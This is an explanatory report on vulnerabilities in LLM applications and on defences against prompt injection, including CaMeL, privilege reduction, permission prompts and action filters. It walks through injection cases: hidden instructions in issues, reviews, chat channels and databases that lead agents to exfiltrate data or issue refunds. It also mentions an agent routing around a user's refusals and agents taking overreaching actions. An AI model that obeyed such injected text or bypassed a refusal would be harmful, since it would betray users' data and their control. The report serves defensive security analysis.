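| Prompt injection | Input changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend | 18 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | The application exposes private data | 17 |
| Unbounded consumption | Uncontrolled use exhausts computing resources or runs up costs | 17 |
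| Improper output handling | The application uses the model's output without checking it | 12 |
| Data and model poisoning | Attackers corrupt training data or stored documents | 7 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in the numerical representations used to search texts | 1 |
| System prompt leakage | Users can read the developer's hidden instructions | 0 |
| Misinformation | The model gives false but credible answers | 0 |

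The 44 supply chain cases partly reflect the source of the data. GitHub's advisories are about packages, and almost any flaw in a package is a supply chain problem for a company that builds on it. The label is also broad, occurring with 37 different weaknesses, most often OS command injection and missing authentication.

The combinations are more informative. One advisory, GHSA-3ch2-jxxc-v4xf, describes this chain:

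1. An attacker's text reaches the model's prompt and influences the arguments of a tool call, which is prompt injection.
2. The application does not restrict those arguments, which is improper output handling.
3. The application passes the arguments to an interface that executes them, and the model has no need for that much power, which is excessive agency.

Seven advisories combined all three risks. The hotel agent built on Semantic Kernel failed in much the same way, when a city name supplied by the model reached Python's eval function. Ordinary code at the second or third step could stop the attack, even if the model obeys the attacker.

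The annotation depends on a list that has since changed. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that the 2026 edition includes "hidden context exposure" and no longer has a heading for system prompt leakage. Repeating the study using the new list would therefore produce somewhat different counts from the same advisories.

### How many flaws need the model

Ma and colleagues started with 230 open-source components listed on Huntr, a platform that pays researchers for reporting flaws in AI software. They searched the US National Vulnerability Database, GitHub's advisories and the public database OSV for records with one of these components as the affected product. Removing duplicates left 2,888 vulnerabilities.

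Five security researchers then examined the descriptions, demonstration attacks, discussions and patches. For each vulnerability, they identified what the attacker controls, traced how it reaches the dangerous operation, and decided whether the model had to take part. They labelled the records independently before discussing disagreements, but did not report how often they had agreed. If the evidence was insufficient, they did not count the flaw as LLM-in-the-loop.

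They judged 2,772 of the vulnerabilities to be unrelated to LLMs, which is partly because Huntr's list includes general computing frameworks. Of the other 116, 75 were LLM-ecosystem vulnerabilities, which an attacker can exploit without the model taking part, and 41 were LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities. The researchers divided the 41 by what the model does:

| Type | What happens | Vulnerabilities |
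|---|---|---|
| Generated code | The application executes code or expressions from the model | 20 |
| Generated queries | The application runs database queries from the model | 7 |
| Agent or tool actions | The model chooses a privileged tool or its arguments | 7 |
| Output rendering | The application displays the model's output unsafely | 4 |
| Output parsing | A flaw in the code that parses the model's output or acts on it | 3 |

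Four weakness labels (code injection, SQL injection, command injection and a general category for injection) account for 27 of the 41, or 65.9%. Among the 75 LLM-ecosystem vulnerabilities, path traversal, cross-site scripting, server-side request forgery and resource exhaustion are more common, as in other software.

The share of vulnerabilities that need a language model is even lower in an older dataset, LLMSCBench. Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025) built it for *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* by collecting 3,859 applications from the site Hugging Face and identifying every library they used, directly or through other libraries. It contains 1,229 vulnerabilities in these libraries, some dating from 2008. The 2026 study reports that only 11 of the 1,229 vulnerabilities need a language model.

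Shifat and colleagues did not ask whether the model was necessary, but their counts allow a rough comparison. Prompt injection, improper output handling and excessive agency are the labels most directly about what the model does. They appear 18 + 12 + 20 = 50 times, but many advisories have more than one of them. Subtracting the advisories shared by each pair of labels (10, 10 and 8) and adding back the seven with all three gives

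50 − 28 + 7 = 29

advisories with at least one of these labels. Without excessive agency, which can also describe a flaw that needs no action by the model, the number is 20.

| Set of records | Involve the model | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libraries behind 3,859 applications | 11 | 1,229 | 0.9% |
| All records for Huntr's 230 components | 41 | 2,888 | 1.4% |
| The records judged related to LLMs | 41 | 116 | 35% |
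| GitHub advisories with OWASP labels | 29 | 100 | 29% |

The two low shares measure how much the model adds to all the flaws in the software an LLM application might contain. They are low mainly because such an application depends on a lot of ordinary software. The two high shares come closer to describing flaws in software written specifically for language models.

The 35% is probably too high even for that. Shifat and colleagues found 226 advisories in 13 months for packages built to run or organise LLMs, three times the 75 LLM-ecosystem vulnerabilities that Ma and colleagues counted over about three years. The lists of packages differ, but the gap suggests that Ma and colleagues set aside many ordinary flaws in LLM software as unrelated to LLMs. Including those flaws would make the 41 a smaller share.

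The studies agree that attackers can exploit most of the recorded flaws without the model, and that the flaws that do require it usually come from a long-known type of coding mistake. They don't show whether LLM applications have more flaws than other applications, because neither study includes similar software without a model for comparison or counts the installations at risk. A flaw can also require the model without being amplified by it, as in the homework helper example.

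### Severity

Of the 41 LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities, 21 (51.2%) have a critical severity score, compared with about 20% of Shifat and colleagues' advisories. But 41 is a small sample. If it were drawn at random from a larger population of such flaws, the true share of critical ones could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 66%.

It's also unclear how much more severe these flaws are than others. The abstract of Ma and colleagues' paper gives 15.5% more critical cases than among LLM-ecosystem vulnerabilities and 30.3% more than among conventional ones. The body of the paper gives 28.8% and 35.1%, which are averages over several datasets, and the abstract doesn't explain the difference. The 15.5 may be a mistake, because the same number appears later in the paper as a difference in repair rates.

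The choice between these figures affects how easily chance could explain the gap. If they are percentage points and the comparison group has 75 vulnerabilities, like the study's LLM-ecosystem group, two equally severe groups would differ by 15.5 points or more about one time in ten, and by 28.8 points or more less than one time in 500.

Even a real gap would need careful interpretation, because nearly half of the 41 vulnerabilities involve running code from the model, and CVSS gives high scores to flaws that let a remote attacker run code, with or without a model. Neither study compares code injection through a model with ordinary code injection, which would be a fairer test. CVSS also rates attack difficulty only coarsely, so it can't distinguish a model that follows an injected instruction every time from one that does so once in 1,000 tries.

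Severity also says nothing about how often attackers use a flaw, and neither study checked its vulnerabilities against CISA's list of exploited ones.

### How well AI agents repair these flaws

Ma and colleagues tested automated repair on all 116 vulnerabilities, pairing each of five repair tools with each of four models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.2-Codex, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M2.5). Each of the 20 pairings received a description of the flaw but no hints about the fix. A patch counted as successful only if the software still built and worked normally and the patch blocked every version of the attack. Two of the tools handle only Python, so they attempted 35 of the 41 LLM-in-the-loop flaws and 50 of the other 75.

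The researchers replayed fixed malicious outputs in these tests instead of running a live model, which makes the results repeatable. The experiment therefore measures whether the software is safe once the model has produced something harmful, not how easily an attacker can make it do so.

On average, the pairings repaired 25.8% of the LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities, 10.8 percentage points less than for the LLM-ecosystem ones. The difficulty is uneven, as the combined results of all 20 pairings show:

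| Vulnerabilities | Attempts | Successful repairs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code | 400 | 135 | 34% |
| Generated queries | 132 | 16 | 12% |
| Agent or tool actions | 116 | 12 | 10% |
| Output rendering | 64 | 5 | 8% |
| Output parsing | 60 | 33 | 55% |
| All LLM-in-the-loop | 772 | 201 | 26% |
| LLM-ecosystem | 1,300 | 491 | 38% |

These totals come from the paper's counts for each type. In four rows of the published results, those counts don't match the overall figure, and in two of the four the overall figures seem to be swapped. The errors cancel out, so the combined success rate is the same with either set of figures.

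Agents repaired flaws in generated code almost as often as flaws that don't need the model. The researchers say this is because flaws in generated code usually sit at a visible call to a function such as eval. Almost all of the shortfall comes from the 18 vulnerabilities involving queries, tool actions and rendering, where a patch has to block harmful output while allowing similar output that users want.

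In LlamaIndex, a framework that connects models to data, an attacker could make the model write a query that created files on the server through SQLite's ATTACH command. One agent blocked queries containing the word "attach", which also blocked legitimate queries with "attach" in a column name. The developers instead configured the database engine to refuse the ATTACH action. In ChuanhuChatGPT, a chat interface, an agent neutralised HTML in the usual path for messages but missed a second path, and one version of the attack still worked.

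Most of the failed patches passed only one of the two kinds of test. In 219 cases the software worked normally but remained open to attack, and in 120 cases the patch stopped the attack but broke a normal function. An agent that relies on the existing tests of normal function would therefore miss the more common failure.

Other differences between the two groups explain some of the gap in repair rates. Ma and colleagues estimated an odds ratio of 0.58, where the odds are the number of repaired flaws divided by the number left unrepaired. If agents repair 37% of LLM-ecosystem flaws, this ratio means they repair 25% of LLM-in-the-loop flaws. After the researchers adjusted for repair tool, programming language, severity and year together, the ratio was 0.78, which raises the 25% to about 31%. The adjustment cuts the gap by about half, and they give no margin of error for the adjusted result.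 They treat it as confirmation because the ratio is still below 1.

The best pairing, OpenHands with GPT-5.2-Codex, repaired 54% of the LLM-in-the-loop flaws and 56% of the others, so a good enough tool and model may remove most of the difference in repair rates. The LLM-in-the-loop flaws still seem to take more work to fix, since the human developers' median patch changed 43 lines for them, compared with 14 for the LLM-ecosystem flaws.

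The paper's comparison with conventional vulnerabilities is weaker. It has conventional results for only seven of the 20 pairings, and six of those come from SWE-bench, a test of fixing ordinary GitHub issues. Those seven pairings scored on average about 24 points higher on the conventional tests than on the LLM-in-the-loop flaws, whereas the paper reports a gap of 15.5 points.

### Prompt injection as a weakness of its own

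Shifat and colleagues found no new weaknesses, which seems to conflict with MITRE's catalogue, where prompt injection has had an entry since November 2024. That entry, *CWE-1427*, describes products that build prompts from outside text in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish that text from the developer's instructions. This label was available for GitHub's advisories throughout the study period, but it is not among the ten most common.

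The two are compatible because they classify different things. Shifat and colleagues looked for new mistakes in code. Code that adds a CV to a prompt does what its developer intended, and the failure lies in how the model responds to the text. MITRE defines weaknesses by insecure behaviour, whether it comes from the design, the code, the configuration or the data that shaped a model, so prompt injection can be a weakness in its own right even if the code contains no new type of mistake.

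MITRE also treats CWE-1427 as a kind of command injection. Its example is a program that asks a chatbot to explain the difference between two CWE numbers. An attacker types a number followed by a request for a pirate poem about a parrot, which the program can block by accepting only "CWE-" followed by digits. That fix works because the valid inputs have a fixed form, unlike a CV or an email. The entry still rates cleaning up user input as highly effective in general, which is hard to reconcile with how easily attackers got past most of the defences Nasr and colleagues tested.

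In April 2026, MITRE tried to separate AI weaknesses from ordinary ones. Its *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* contains only four: prompt injection, unchecked output from generative AI, unsafe model settings, and failure to handle inputs altered to fool a recognition system. But *General Software Weaknesses that Appear in Products that Use or Support AI/ML* also includes the first three, although it is meant for weaknesses that are also common in products without AI. MITRE acknowledges that the boundary is still hard to draw and that many reports about AI stem from common software weaknesses.

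The classification depends heavily on who does it. For example, MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* lists excessive agency as another name for execution with unnecessary privileges, a breach of least privilege, while Singh and colleagues match it with missing authorization and missing authentication. They also found existing CWE entries for all of OWASP's ten LLM risks except misinformation, but only by linking prompt injection to cross-site scripting and three kinds of injection as well as to CWE-1427.

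Few people use the CWE label for prompt injection. The vulnerability tracker of CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, listed 29 vulnerabilities under *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* in November 2026, and 8,984 under *Improper Control of Generation of Code ('Code Injection')*, an older and broader category. The code injection entries include the flaw in Langroid's database assistant, in which an injected prompt could lead to control of the server. MITRE's guidance contributes to the label's low use by suggesting that indirect prompt injection may belong under a different weakness. Counting prompt injections by CWE label would miss most of the cases that matter.

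### Flaws that never get a record

Both studies cover open-source software that people install. The provider of a hosted product such as ChatGPT or Microsoft 365 Copilot can fix a flaw on its own servers, so customers have nothing to update and the provider has less reason to publish an advisory. EchoLeak, a flaw in Copilot, received a CVE number but would not appear in either study because Copilot is not a package or an open-source component.

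Some vendors have also fixed serious flaws without assigning them CVE numbers. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* describes prompt injection attacks on the companies' AI agents. In one, GitHub's Copilot agent followed instructions hidden in an issue that a developer had assigned to it. Anthropic rated the flaw in its agent 9.4 out of 10, paid the researcher $100 and updated its documentation. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, first dismissed the report and later paid $500. None of the three companies assigned a CVE number or published an advisory.

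Companies' rules for accepting vulnerability reports may widen this gap. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found that 44% of vendors, often those that build applications on generative AI, did not mention AI in their policies. Conventional security problems were in scope in 90% of cases, prompt injection in 71% and jailbreaking in 27%. A researcher who finds a prompt injection in an application may therefore have nobody to report it to, and the flaw may never enter the databases that both studies used.

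The records are biased in more than one direction. The same study found nine vendors that paid more for AI flaws than for conventional ones, and four that paid less. Higher rewards attract more researchers, so some model-related flaws may be overrepresented in the products of companies that pay for them. Even so, the records are thinnest for hosted assistants, which read the most text from strangers and often have access to private data.

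## Which remedies work and what they cost

Most flaws in the vulnerability records come from long-known mistakes that long-known remedies fix. Updating FFmpeg removed the known flaw from the video service that Microsoft's red team attacked, and a login check would have kept CodeWall's agent from reaching the endpoint it used to get into Lilli's database. Natanzi and Tang match defences to each stage of an LLM application's life. Many of these defences are older than language models, such as signed files, dependency scanning, sandboxes, access control, audit logs and patching.

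| Failure | Remedy | Older than language models? | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated component | Install the fix and isolate the component | Yes | Flaws nobody has found yet |
| Missing login or ownership check | Check every request in ordinary code | Yes | Nothing, once every path has the check |
| Model output run as code | Treat whatever the model supplies as hostile | Yes, for users' input | Harmful requests in a valid form |
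| Too many rights | Grant fewer, and reduce them while the model reads strangers' text | Partly | Misuse of the remaining rights |
| Text that the model obeys | Separate planning from reading, ask the user, filter | Partly | Some successful attacks or some unfinished tasks |

The remedies in the first two rows take labour and time, and they don't work until someone applies them, which took the organisations in Verizon's data a median of 43 days. Isolation is harder for an agent than for a video converter. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but demanding, because each new ability needs its own configuration and anything that needs network access breaks the isolation.

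The remedy in the third row fully closes the flaw if the model supplies only a value, as in the hotel search. If the model writes a whole query, as in the database assistant, a strict repair also blocks legitimate questions. Ma and colleagues tested automated patches, and some failed for this reason.

These repairs don't make the model trustworthy. Suppose the shop's refund function accepts only digits, refunds only the logged-in customer's own orders and never refunds more than the price paid. A customer asks when a parcel will arrive, and the assistant reads a product review containing malicious instructions and refunds the order. The refund passes every check, though neither the customer nor the shop wanted it.

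### Lowering the model's rights to those of the author

David C recommends giving a model no more rights than the person whose text it is processing, a rule that came out of an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. A stranger who emails an employee can't search the employee's mailbox, so a model reading the stranger's email shouldn't be able to either.

Here is how the rule would work in an email assistant when an employee asks, "What is the current status of Project A?"

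1. The model has read only the employee's words, so it has the employee's rights. It can search the mailbox, read the calendar and send messages.
2. It asks for messages about Project A. Ordinary code runs the search and returns a list of message numbers, so nobody else's text has reached the model yet.
3. The model opens a message from a supplier. The only thing a supplier can do to this mailbox is put a message in it, so the application withdraws searching, calendar access and sending. The model can still write text for the employee to read. The application shows that text without links or images, which could carry private information out.
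4. The model opens a message from a colleague, who has more rights than the supplier. The supplier's text is still in the model's input, so the rights stay at the supplier's level.
5. The model writes its summary. The application then clears the input, and the next request starts with full rights again.

The supplier can still mislead the employee by getting a false claim into the summary, but could have made the same claim in an ordinary email. The table shows what happens to other requests, three of which come from a case study by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues.

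| Request | Under the rule |
|---|---|
| Summarise the emails about a project | Works, without links or images |
| Tell my regular collaborators that I'm away next week | Works if ordinary code picks the recipients, for example by counting meetings, and the model reads no mail |
| Reply to this email with the information the sender wants | Fails, because the sender has no right to search the mailbox |
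| Accept invitations when I'm free | Fails, because the person inviting has no right to read the calendar |

The last two requests save the most work. The employee can still have the model draft a reply, but has to find the information and send the reply themselves.

The rule also depends on knowing who wrote a text. A sender's address can be forged, a colleague may forward a stranger's message, and a shared document may have ten authors. This is Saltzer and Schroeder's old requirement that a system identify the source of every request. An application that can't meet it has to treat text of uncertain authorship as a stranger's, so the assistant loses its rights even when reading much of the mail from colleagues.

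### Six designs that limit what injected text can do

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues similarly start from the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on the current kind of language model can be reliably safe, so they propose six designs that each give up some generality.

| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
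|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed menu of actions and never sees their results | Trigger an action on the menu |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any outside data | Change what goes into those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model, without tools, reads each document and returns something very limited, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
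| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools but never sees untrusted text, and a second model reads that text but has no tools | Corrupt the values that the second model returns |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a whole program, which calls tools and models without tools | Corrupt the values in the program |
| Context minimisation | The application turns the user's request into a query, then deletes the request before the model writes its answer | Influence the query |

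Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. Under "plan, then execute", the assistant commits to two calls, one that reads the calendar and one that emails the boss. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry can't add a third call or change the recipient, but it can rewrite the whole message.

Planning protects less when the tools are general. Even if a file assistant commits to using only the commands for finding and moving files, injected text could make it find confidential files and move them to a public network drive.

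Map-reduce gives an attacker less influence over the assistant. If an assistant has to collect this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department, a separate copy of the model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can still get a malicious file included, but could do the same with a forged invoice. The design doesn't suit tasks that require the model to compare documents or follow a reference from one to another.

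The database assistant shows the tradeoff between security and usefulness most clearly. If no model may read query results, instructions in a delivery note can't affect the assistant, but the assistant also can't notice that its first query didn't answer the question and write a better one.

### CaMeL: planning without looking

The most developed version of "code, then execute" is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. Suppose a user asks an assistant to tell Bob that the meeting is at three, and Bob's address is somewhere in the team's chat channel. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give an example that simplifies to this:

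```
chat = read_channel("general")
addr = ask_reader("What is Bob's email address?", chat)
send_message(addr, "The meeting is at 3pm")
```

CaMeL handles the request in four steps:

1. The planning model sees the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes this program. It never sees the chat.
2. An interpreter runs the program. It stores the chat in a variable and tags it with its source and with the people allowed to read it.
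3. The reading model, which has no tools, looks through the chat and returns a value in the form of an email address. The new value inherits the chat's tags.
4. Before the message goes out, the interpreter runs a policy, a short piece of ordinary code that looks at the tool, its arguments and their tags, and then allows or refuses the call.

If someone in the channel writes "send me the payroll file", the reading model may be fooled, but it has no tool for sending files and the program has no line that sends the payroll file. If someone writes "Bob has a new address" and gives their own, the program runs as planned but uses the attacker's address. Planning alone doesn't stop this attack, which is why CaMeL also tags values with their source. A policy that refuses recipients from untrusted sources would then block the message.

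It would also block the message if the address were really Bob's, because his real address comes through the same channel. The user would then have to confirm it. A lenient policy lets some attacks through and a strict one interrupts the user more often, so the balance depends largely on who writes the policies.

CaMeL's tags address the problem Hardy found in Tymshare's compiler, which acted on two people's authority and couldn't record which one a request relied on. The method also draws on 1970s research into tracking how information flows through programs, though the combination is new.

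### How many tasks CaMeL completes

An attack success rate of zero means little by itself, because an agent that refuses to work also achieves it. *The Same Zero* (2026) used the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks with attacks hidden in the data, to test a defence that restricts the agent to tools chosen in advance. No attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 25.0% of its tasks, compared with 86.6% without the defence.

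CaMeL's developers reported a much smaller loss. In the revised version of their paper, CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with its security guarantees in force, while an undefended system solved 84%. Other researchers measured far larger losses:

- *AgentSys* (2026) ran CaMeL with GPT-4o-mini, a small model. It completed 30.0% of tasks when no attack was present, compared with 63.5% for the undefended agent. Attacks succeeded 30.7% of the time without a defence and never with CaMeL.
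- *SecureClaw* (2026) counted 29 completed tasks out of 97 with CaMeL and 59 with its own system. None of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded.
- *ATrust* (2026) used Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that CaMeL completed 33.8 percentage points fewer tasks under attack than the undefended agent.

All three come from papers that present a competing defence. The choice of model also matters, because CaMeL's planner has to write a correct program for data it has never seen. It therefore needs a description of each tool's output format, which AgentDojo's tool descriptions don't include. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) added the missing descriptions, as CaMeL's developers had done, because they found performance was poor without this kind of help. A test that omits them would understate how well CaMeL can perform.

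Peters-Gill and colleagues also tested newer models on 112 industrial maintenance tasks in which several agents work together. CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 points on average across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

CaMeL's measured security benefit also shrinks with stronger models. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks on undefended agents succeeded 36.1% of the time with GPT-4.1, 1.5% with Fable 5, and in none of 949 cases with GPT-5.5. With GPT-5.5, this benchmark alone therefore gives no reason to accept CaMeL's losses. However, its attacks are fixed, and attackers who adapt have broken defences that had passed such tests. With a strong model, CaMeL mainly protects against attacks that nobody has tried yet.

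Most of the tasks that fail do so because CaMeL plans before it reads any data. An ordinary agent that opens an email and finds that the answer is in another document can fetch that document. CaMeL can do so only if its planner foresaw the need. The program can also run on wrong data. In several cases an agent couldn't find records for the requested dates and returned those for nearby dates, which the program used as if they were correct.

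### Successors and remaining gaps

CaMeL protects a single agent, but many products use several. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinator asked a database agent for information about job applicants, summarised it, and told a notification agent to send it to a colleague. All three ran CaMeL. An instruction hidden in the database had no effect on the database agent or the coordinator. But the coordinator then pasted the summary, including the instruction, into its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

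Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each request two parts. One carries instructions and may not contain anything that came from a tool, and the other carries data that the receiving planner never sees. Attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time when each agent ran CaMeL separately and never with multi-CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL lowered task success on the maintenance tasks by a further 3.2 points.

CaMeL checks each tool call as it happens, so a long plan may fail only at its last step, wasting the earlier work. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension translates the plan into a diagram of all the states it can pass through and checks it against the rules before anything runs. One rule might be that an agent can't disconnect a computer from the network without approval. If some path breaks the rule, the planner receives that path as a counterexample and tries again. The check simplifies loops, so it can reject some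 safe plans.

Agents that operate a screen are the hardest to protect this way. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a program, without seeing the screen, that covered every situation the agent might meet. These programs averaged 213 lines and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and five calls for AgentDojo's tasks. About half of each program was fallback code that never ran. The agent kept at most 57% of the strongest models' performance.

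Attackers could also choose among the planned fallbacks. If the program includes a step that dismisses cookie notices, an advertisement that looks like one can get the agent to click through to the attacker's site. Foerster and colleagues left out CaMeL's policies because a click has no fixed meaning that a policy could check.

CaMeL's interpreter also has a gap. Suppose a program sends a report to one fixed address if a message contains the word "urgent" and to another if it doesn't. A stranger's message then determines who gets the report, but CaMeL may still label the chosen address as trusted. Better tracking could fix this flaw in the current software.

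Other designs let the agent change its plan but still let a few attacks succeed. *Kairos* (2026), which checks actions as they leave the agent, reduced the attack success rate on open-ended tasks from 37.8% to 1.7%. Without an attack, it completed almost as many tasks as the undefended agent (51.7% compared with 53.3%), but under attack it completed 37.1% compared with 55.5%. Attackers who optimised their injections against it succeeded 8.8% of the time. *ATrust* reports attack success rates of 0.2% to 4.5%, and more tasks completed under attack than the undefended agent in eight of ten settings.

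Open-ended tasks may give a more realistic measure than AgentDojo of how much defences reduce task completion. *AgentDyn* (2026), the benchmark behind those Kairos figures, found that GPT-4o agents completed far fewer tasks with any of the defences it tested than without one, although most of the defences had done reasonably well on AgentDojo. All these results come from benchmarks, so they don't show how the designs would perform in products people use every day.

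### Asking the user

A simpler remedy is to ask the user before the agent does anything important. This would have stopped EchoLeak's image request or the Supabase assistant's new message if the user had seen and understood the request.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent accept 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one of each tester's permission prompts with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused early in a session, and about 5% did after 50 or more prompts.

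The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer protecting a real database, and the true rate of catching dangerous commands may be higher. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to show that prompts work badly, because it was replacing them with an automatic check. Even so, a safeguard that misses more than 80% of obviously dangerous commands would need to catch far more of them to be reliable.

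The problem also appears outside that experiment. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that people reviewing AI-written code approved more of it over time and wrote 28% fewer comments. They may have approved more because they had come to trust a good tool, but the drop in comments suggests they were also looking less closely. Developers interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews when short of time. One had refused several requests, but the agent carried on another way.

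Letting people set rules in advance seems likely to reduce the number of prompts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond what they had asked for.

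| Arrangement | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions approved when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 40.3% |
| A model approves some actions and asks about the rest | 10.0 | 46.1% |
| Follow the user's own rules | 10.9 | 66.8% |

People who wrote rules could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which put off the decision, and then approved requests more often than people who were asked about every action. The rule writers stopped about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with about 60% for the other group.

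Approving an unrequested action isn't always a mistake, since many people may have been glad that the assistant called the airport to confirm their flight. Some participants also joined the rules group after random assignment ended. Still, the study gives no reason to expect users' own rules to make approval safer.

Asking users for approval works better when the requests are rare and easy to understand. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans the agent proposes. A plan describes the work in terms the user cares about, while a prompt may show a command that few people could judge. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider it reasonable for an email assistant to ask before sending each message, because the user expects to send it. But even a careful user could miss confidential data encoded in invisible characters.

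### Filters that read text and judge actions

Filters automate the checking. Some look for injected instructions in what the model reads, and others judge what the agent is about to do. Anthropic uses both in Claude Code's auto mode. A scanner examines web pages, files and tool results, and adds a warning if something looks like an attack. A separate model judges each risky action before it runs.

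The judging model receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the tool results, where injected text would arrive, and the agent's own explanations, which might lead the judge to a bad decision. For example, if the agent follows an instruction in a file to post the user's passwords to a website, the judge receives the attempted post and the user's messages, which never mention the website, but not the file.

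The judging takes place in two stages, and the results show the trade-off between security and usefulness:

| Stage | Harmless actions wrongly blocked | Real overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast check | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Fast check, then careful reasoning about whatever it flagged | 0.4% | 17% |

The final column covers only 52 actions, so the 17% is about nine misses. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some work hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the work's history.

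At a false block rate of 0.4%, an agent that takes 200 checked actions has about a 55% chance of at least one false block (1 − 0.996²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55). Anthropic limits the disruption by telling the agent to find another way instead of ending the session. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, the user has to step in, which also limits how many tries an attacker gets.

Testers refused 13.6% of the 1,053 dangerous commands, while the automatic check blocked 89%. The check blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers refused only six that it had allowed. Requiring both to approve each command would have stopped 943 (89.6%), so human review would have added almost nothing to the automatic check.

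Results were better still for injection attacks. Trajectory Labs tried 72 attack scenarios ten times each on three Claude models in auto mode, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. Most of the resistance came from the models themselves, because attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time with the safeguards switched off. The attackers had also prepared their injections against an older Claude model and didn't adapt them to the new ones. In a separate test, Apollo Research designed attacks to find the filter's weak points and still got past it 7% of the time after Anthropic had strengthened it.

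Willison accepts that auto mode is safer than constant approval prompts, but wants more independent evidence on prompt injection. In his example, a software package's instructions tell developers to download model files before running its tests, and the download command is malicious. A judge given only the command has little basis for blocking it, because fetching files before a test is normal.

Less carefully tuned filters can prevent an agent from completing many of its tasks. In *CT0* (2026), a guard model reduced successful attacks from 16 to 4 out of 64, but it also reduced the tasks the agent completed when there was no attack from 23 to 13 out of 32. With a better guard, two attacks succeeded and the agent completed 22 tasks. A fixed pattern filter stopped both families of attack in the test, but the agent completed only 18 of 64 tasks under attack, compared with 42 without the filter.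 David C warns developers about any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

### Leaving the model out

David C's last resort is not to use a language model where a system can't tolerate the remaining risk. One example is a company that lets an agent read suppliers' invoices and release payments. A supplier can send any number of invoices, each successful attack pays well, and the money may be impossible to recover, so even a 0.1% success rate would be too high.

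One objection is that giving the job to people has risks too. Criminals already fool clerks with forged invoices, and Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands that its filter blocked. A company that rejects a model because it sometimes fails becomes less secure if it gives the job to people who fail more often.

That objection is strong for slips and accidents but weaker for deliberate attacks. An attacker can practise on a copy of a widely used model thousands of times before sending an invoice, which isn't possible with a particular clerk. The same invoice may then work on every company that uses the model, whereas clerks differ and warn their colleagues. Average failure rates in an experiment don't capture either difference.

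A stronger objection is that a company can use a model without fully trusting it. The payment system could use a model only to read the invoice and return a supplier number and an amount. Ordinary code would then compare both with the purchase order and pay only the bank account already on file. An injected instruction could change the two values, but wrong values would normally fail the comparison, and correct ones would pay what the company owes. The system could no longer handle invoices that match no order, so a person would have to.

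David C's advice is therefore sound for a model that can take irreversible actions while it reads strangers' text, but too broad if it rules out models in every system that handles money or secrets. Willison draws a similar conclusion for his own work and is looking for ways to run agents productively without giving them access to data or tools that could cause harm.
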